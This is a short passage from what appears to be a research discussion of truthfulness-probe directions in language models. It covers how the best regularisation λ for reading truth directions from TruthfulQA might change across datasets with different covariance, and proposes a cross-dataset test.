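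They computed the truthfulness directions from one half of TruthfulQA and tested them on the other half, so the best λ for reading, about τ, applies to new questions of the same kind. They cite earlier work in which truth probes trained on one dataset did poorly on others. If the covariance differs between datasets, the best λ for reading should rise, because a correction based on one dataset's covariance would be less useful on another. Repeating the measurement with training and test questions from different datasets would show whether the best direction for reading then moves closer to the best direction for changing the model.
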